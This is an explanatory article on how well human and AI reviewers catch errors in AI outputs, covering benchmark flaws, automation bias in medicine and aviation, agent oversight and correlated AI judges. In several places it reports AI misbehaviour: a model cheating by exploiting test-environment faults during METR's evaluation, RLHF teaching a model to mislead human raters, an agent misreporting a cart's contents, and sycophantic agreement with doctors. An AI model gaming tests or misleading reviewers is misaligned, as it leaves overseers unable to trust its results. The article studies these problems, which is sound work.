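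OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

Faulty tests can also reward a model for memorizing the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the project's release notes. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes, which suggests that these were in their training data.

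OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and then audited that too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

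*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tests that are too easy to pass.

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from lax tests, and others from good guesses or memory. The score can therefore be too low for one reason and too high for another, and the two errors needn't cancel out.

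### Tests that accept bad code

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into it, may reject a fix that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measured how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to 95 problems without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

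Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

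Some of these fixes did not solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the figure of one half is not a rate of wrong answers. Maintainers still have good reason to refuse working code that will be hard to change later.

The agents also had only one attempt at each fix, while a human contributor can usually revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. An earlier METR comparison found a similar kind of gap on 18 harder tasks, but METR's own staff did the reviewing.

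METR also had maintainers review a few fixes that the tests had rejected, and they found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This result is much more favorable to the tests than OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was very small, and OpenAI searched where wrongful rejections were most likely. For a company that wants to use AI code without a reviewer, wrongly accepted fixes are the more serious problem because they go into the product, whereas a wrongly rejected fix means another attempt.

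### When the system exploits the test

An AI system can also pass without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in how the test is run, rather than a fault in the test itself. The scoring program cannot distinguish the result from an honest success.

METR (2026) encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted as cheating any attempt to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade.

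METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

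All three figures also depend on METR recognising the cheating. People or other programs had to examine how the model got its results, as the researchers did in the fruit-fly test. An organisation that runs the same kind of tests but records only passes and failures would get the most flattering version of the results.

### Who writes the specification

A program can check whether an output meets its specification, but somebody has to make sure the specification describes what people want. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers by name. If the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would accept a proof of this. The specification must also require that the output contain the same customers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, it sets no limit on how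 long the program can take to finish.

This supports having people supervise and step in without approving every step. A mathematician can read a formal statement carefully and let the kernel check the proof. A programmer can similarly review the tests before an agent starts work, but METR's results suggest that someone should still look at the code afterwards, which leaves human reviewers with a lot of work.

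The benefit disappears if the AI system also writes the specification and nobody reads it. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions answered in the 722 manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American on this point. If the mathematicians are right, a Lean proof of such a result shows only that the model answered its own question correctly.

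The case for removing human reviewers altogether is stronger when a program can check the output, but it applies to fewer tasks. When the specification covers everything that matters and the system can't interfere with the checker, having a person read each output adds almost nothing. A proof of a theorem that mathematicians have already stated in Lean meets both conditions. Most software doesn't, because its tests cover only some of what its users need. Prescription renewals are even further from meeting them, because nobody has written down what makes a dose right for a particular patient in a form that a program could check.

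## How well people catch AI errors

When no program can check an output, a person has to. The value of that check depends on the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
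| Correct outputs | about 902 | about 48 | 950 |
| All outputs | about 922 | about 78 | 1,000 |

The residual error, the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, is 20 out of 922, or about 2.2%. Without the reviewer it would be 5%. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

residual error = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If a colleague redoes all 78 rejected outputs correctly, the false alarms only waste time. But if every correct output that the reviewer rejects ends up wrong, the review raises the number of wrong results from 50 to 68.

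The formula also uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the system improves. Suppose a better system makes five errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer reads them all. The reviewer would stop three errors at the original 60% catch rate, but only one if boredom lowered the rate to 20%.

### Pilots and plant operators

Engineers met this problem in factories and aircraft long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on experiments from around 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they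 would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because the computer controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This argument is weak when the check is much easier than the task, such as comparing a reported total with a card charge.

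Researchers studying cockpits were the first to describe a related problem, automation bias, which can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong recommendation.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only the flight instruments did better than those who had its help.

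*Automation* compared performance on exactly the same events with and without an aid, and attributed the omission errors to the aid rather than to general carelessness. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past both. But people who look at the same screen may well miss the same things. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission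 errors, so it is probably easier to teach people to doubt a recommendation than to notice that one is missing.

Doctors who want a named professional to approve each output expect accountability to make that person careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's account of what they checked is weak evidence that they checked it.

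Research on complacency, which means monitoring a machine less than one should, also suggests that a machine's good record makes people worse at checking it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a machine was less reliable, though they still noticed fewer than when they did the job by hand. Some automated systems fail only once in 10 million hours of use, so most of their operators will never see an error. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that these operators tend to underestimate the chance of one.

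### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how far doctors would follow wrong advice from a chatbot. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

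Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with some flawed advice.

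These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three clean cases, they scored about 62% on the altered ones. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The bad advice may have had a larger effect on the physicians who read it than the averages show.

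The trial compared bad advice with good advice but had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better with no chatbot. A separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have such a group. It also tested AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom finished. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials used different doctors at different times, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, doctors in the first trial scored 73.3% with half of the advice deliberately spoiled, which is far above 42.6%. Bad advice clearly hurts, but even an unreliable chatbot may have been better for these doctors than none.

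A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning helps. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups were given deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with a numeric rating, which was the average of three ratings from language models of different families. Physicians with the warning scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

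The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be very small. The 7.6-point gain also doesn't show that the warning recovers half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because Qazi and colleagues used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice to show how much the bad advice lowered scores. The higher average doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more bad advice or relied more on good advice. The trial does suggest that they could have done better on these cases, and that their mistakes came partly from not knowing where to look.

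*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made larger errors. Each of 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still gave a wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

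Researchers have also compared people's accuracy with and without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI support than with none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another experiment, in which predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations of the predictions raised it to 63.9%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

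These experiments establish that wrong advice misleads qualified people, but they don't give the catch rate for any actual clinic, because researchers planted the errors. In the Pakistani trials, half of the cases contained an error, and a doctor who met that many at work would probably soon stop trusting the tool. Real errors are rarer, which might make doctors less watchful than they were in the trials. But doctors may read a made-up case less carefully than a real patient's. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

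Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes that doctors wrote with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. If the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, a program should have been able to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about how well they catch errors, because a doctor could adopt an occasional wrong suggestion without making the notes look different as a group.

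### Checking an agent's steps

An agent that has searched several websites leaves more to check than a single recommendation does. It usually supplies a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors with such traces. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and lets the user edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions.

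The first study gave participants three jobs to run at once.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

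These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often the reviewer catches errors. They do show that a person can notice a mistake and still fail to get it corrected. It was also sometimes unclear what counted as a mistake. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state. One participant got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. Only the user can make such judgments, which is a reason to keep a person involved even if agents become very accurate.

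In the second study, participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were right, using three hand-made summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text justifying the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, averaging nearly nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for each of the others. Each design was used on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

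Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This complicates the advice that Passi and Singh drew from the fruit-fly test, where researchers found a mistake only by looking at the method. Reviewers need to see the method, but a tidy outline of it can hide a mistake in one of the steps, such as copying the wrong number from the right page.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

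With the new interface, people took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9%, but the confidence interval is so wide that the interface could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because the checklist showed a green check mark next to a requirement even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

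Only one set of counts fits the published averages. In it, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with both the ordinary trace and the new interface, a little below the 60% in the invented example at the start. Overall accuracy was higher with the new interface only because false alarms fell from two to none.

With so few judgments, the true catch rate could easily be 40% or 70%. The participants also weren't specialists, and most people take more care over their own money than over a test question. But the participants knew their job was to find errors, had time to do it and could repeat the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in daily use.

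### Whether the person adds anything

A reviewer who misses errors can still be worth having if the AI system would do worse alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, but better than people without AI. Others sometimes quote the first result as people with AI doing worse than either alone, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do, but that is a harsher claim.

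The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to gain when people alone were better at the task than the AI system, probably because people who are better at a task usually know better when to overrule the machine. However, most of these experiments predate today's models, and many used simpler tools than a chatbot.

Later trials with doctors mostly follow the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases in late 2023. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The Pakistani trial that had a group without AI is a partial exception. Access to the model helped physicians a great deal, but the model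 alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

The exception is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 American doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI system, depending on whether they or the system went first. The system alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the doctors' scores when they used it. Careful design apparently closed most of the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone, but the doctors still didn't measurably improve on the system's average score.

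Doctronic's founders could cite these results in support of removing the doctor. The Utah doctors can reasonably reply that a written case already contains the relevant history, examination and test results. Much of a doctor's work is getting those facts from a patient and noticing when one of them is odd. An average score is also a poor guide to rare, serious errors, and trials with six cases per doctor are far too small to measure them.

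### Outputs that persuade and skills that fade

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, this can teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. Wen and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to judge a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long texts, both before and after the model went through RLHF.

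The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, so the reviewers' catch rate fell by the same amounts, although the reviewers hadn't changed. The experiment supports one step in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues described, in which approvals train a system to win more approvals.

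The judges had only a few minutes per answer, and the models were much weaker than today's. Reviewers with more time or better tools might be fooled less often, and developers can train on program tests and other signals that don't depend on a person's impression. But many workplace reviewers have no more time than those judges did. The result also suggests that a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

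Chatbots can also make checking harder by agreeing with the user. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gave three diagnoses before consulting the AI system. The researchers had told the system to disregard the doctor's answers, but its own list still included all three in 48% of these cases. When the system went first, all three matched in only 3% of cases. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation.

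Reviewers can also lose their skill over time. Bainbridge pointed out that physical and mental skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The operator of an automated plant takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

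Budzyń and colleagues reported something similar among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced the system. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

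Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the fall could have other causes, such as a change in which patients were examined without AI. Doctors might also recover the skill quickly with practice. But if the loss is real, a hospital can't assume that its doctors are still as reliable a backup as when it bought the system.

### Ways to help the reviewer

People often propose that reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI system's answer, so that it can't anchor their judgment. When Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, doctors who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI system's answer first scored 85%. The trial was big enough to detect a ten-point difference but not a three-point one, so it doesn't show that the order is irrelevant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI system's answer first did significantly better,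 by 8.9 points.

Judging first did poorly in this trial, but it should matter most when the AI system's advice is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors to test that. The advice was mostly good, so anchoring on it usually helped. The system also tended to copy the doctors' diagnoses, which may have weakened the second opinion. A better test would include some wrong advice and keep the doctor's answer from the system until it had produced its own.

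Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought. For doctors who judged first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI system and fell in 12. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both of these groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

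An employer could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose it plants 50 errors among a week's outputs and a reviewer catches 30, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also finds 12 real errors that week, there were probably about 20 real errors, and the reviewer missed about eight. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the planted errors are wrong dates and the real ones are overlooked drug interactions, the true catch rate is probably lower.

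Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a machine's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Her objection is less serious if reviewers know that errors are being planted and someone removes them before they can take effect. But reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting anything unusual, so the employer also has to track false alarms. To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A company that adopts AI to save labour may not have budgeted for that training.

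### What would settle the question

None of these experiments compares an AI system acting alone with the same system needing a person's approval, in real work and over months. That comparison would settle whether approval adds safety for a given task. Researchers would randomly assign cases to one arrangement or the other, then count the harm in each group, including harm from delays and wrongful refusals. The reviewers would need their normal workload, and the trial would have to last long enough for them to get used to the system. Because the trial would compare whole groups, it would work even though nobody learns whether a particular rejected output would have done harm.

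A trial of human review needs more cases when the harm is rarer. If serious errors occur in 1% of cases without review and 0.5% with it, about 4,700 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If they occur in one case in 10,000 without review and one in 20,000 with it, each group needs about 470,000 cases. For the rarest and worst errors, planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them may be the only practical way to get evidence.

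Utah could run a trial of this kind on prescription renewals. When the state moves a category of drugs from full review to random checks, it could keep full review for a random half of the patients for a year, then compare bleeding, hospital visits and missed doses between the two groups. If patients whose renewals a doctor reviewed had fewer serious injuries, and no more harm from missed medicine, the Board would have strong evidence for its rule. If the two groups did equally well, and the trial was large enough to rule out a difference that matters, the founders would have the proof they now lack.

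## Using AI to check AI

People who check AI outputs miss errors, get tired and cost money, so developers often use another AI model, called an AI rater, to do the checking. An AI rater can read every output, and some are already more accurate than the people they replaced. But an AI rater can make the same mistakes as the system it judges, and somebody still has to find out how good it is.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

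*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to divide fact-checking between an AI rater and people at Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

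A model can reach different verdicts on different attempts, so the researchers ran the whole procedure 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded attempts in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The AI rater's answer was the most common verdict in the remaining attempts, and its confidence was the share of them with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 33 attempts, the rater's answer was "accurate" with 91% confidence.

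The AI rater agreed with the answer key on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 online workers who weren't specialists in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who judged each sentence raised this to 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI rater.)

The researchers then accepted the AI rater's verdict if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the people's majority verdict.

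| Sentences | Number | AI rater right | People's majority right | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92.4% | about 82% | AI rater's |
| Confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | People's |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | Combined: 89.3% right |

The AI rater was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280 doubtful ones. It was therefore right on 1,513 of the other 1,638, or 92.4%. People were right on about 200 of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining their answers on those 280 with the AI rater's answers on the rest gives 1,713 right answers out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

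The AI rater could partly recognise when a case wasn't routine, a skill that John Whyte of the American Medical Association expects of doctors. The 280 doubtful sentences made up 15% of the total but contained 111 of the 236 errors (47%). Under this rule, no person would have seen the sentences with the other 125 errors, so better reviewers couldn't have caught them. A company that wants fewer mistakes in its chatbot's answers might accept that, but a clinic might not if one of the 125 could be a dangerous dose.

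The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI rater alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

This depends on the AI rater's confidence being informative, and repeated attempts can agree on a wrong answer, as they sometimes did on SimpleQA. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, again with 50 attempts per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the hard multiple-choice science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version that reasoned step by step was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement answers. These models are old, and newer ones should get more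 of the questions right, but a company can't assume that agreement will work as a measure of confidence for its own AI rater. Jain and colleagues' AI rater searched the web afresh on each attempt, which may be one reason its agreement was more informative.

### What to show the person

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI rater could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, on which it was less accurate than they were. They ran ten versions of the task with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work. These are the average scores of individuals in four of the groups:

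| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI rater was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two sets of reasoning, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

(The 45% isn't in the paper but follows from the other two figures in its row.)

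People who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them, which helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. About 40% of its verdicts on these sentences were wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. People over-relied on the AI rater even though the screen warned them that its verdict could be incorrect. In another version, even when people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, those who saw the verdicts still did worse than those without help when the AI rater was wrong.

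People who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion. A quotation can be useful even if the AI rater drew the wrong conclusion from it, which may be why the evidence did no harm on the sentences the rater got wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to help people who see the output of a system they know is usually, but not always, right.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people to get several verdicts on each sentence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. About 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were therefore in the sentences that the AI rater handled alone.

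In a later round, people without help scored 82.7% individually on the full set, up from 75.1%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Combining the AI rater with their majority verdicts gave 90.3%, and showing people the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI rater's verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They had become much better than the AI rater at these sentences, so following it hurt their accuracy more. An employer who tests such a tool on new staff should test it again once those staff have experience.

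### When checkers share mistakes

A developer can add a second AI rater, but like a second human reviewer, it helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Let m be the share of errors that each checker misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16).

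Recent measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 between models' errors is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in a standard test set. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

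Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models the result is 1.4, so all three together provide little more evidence than one. Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors more varied without making the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

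*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, a company that accepts every unanimous verdict without review would let through far more errors than it might expect.

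The models' errors overlap much less on other tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on whether an agent's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The models erred in different ways; GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. A second AI rater may therefore help more when a task requires interpreting requirements than when it has one right answer that several models get wrong.

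Using a different model for the second check seems to help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of the same work shared 52% to 62% of their findings when one model wrote both, and 37% to 46% when different models wrote them. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models.

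AI raters also tend to favour their own output. This is hard to prove because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a model's high scores for its own answers may be deserved. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. It made little difference whether the judges knew which model had written each answer, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard.

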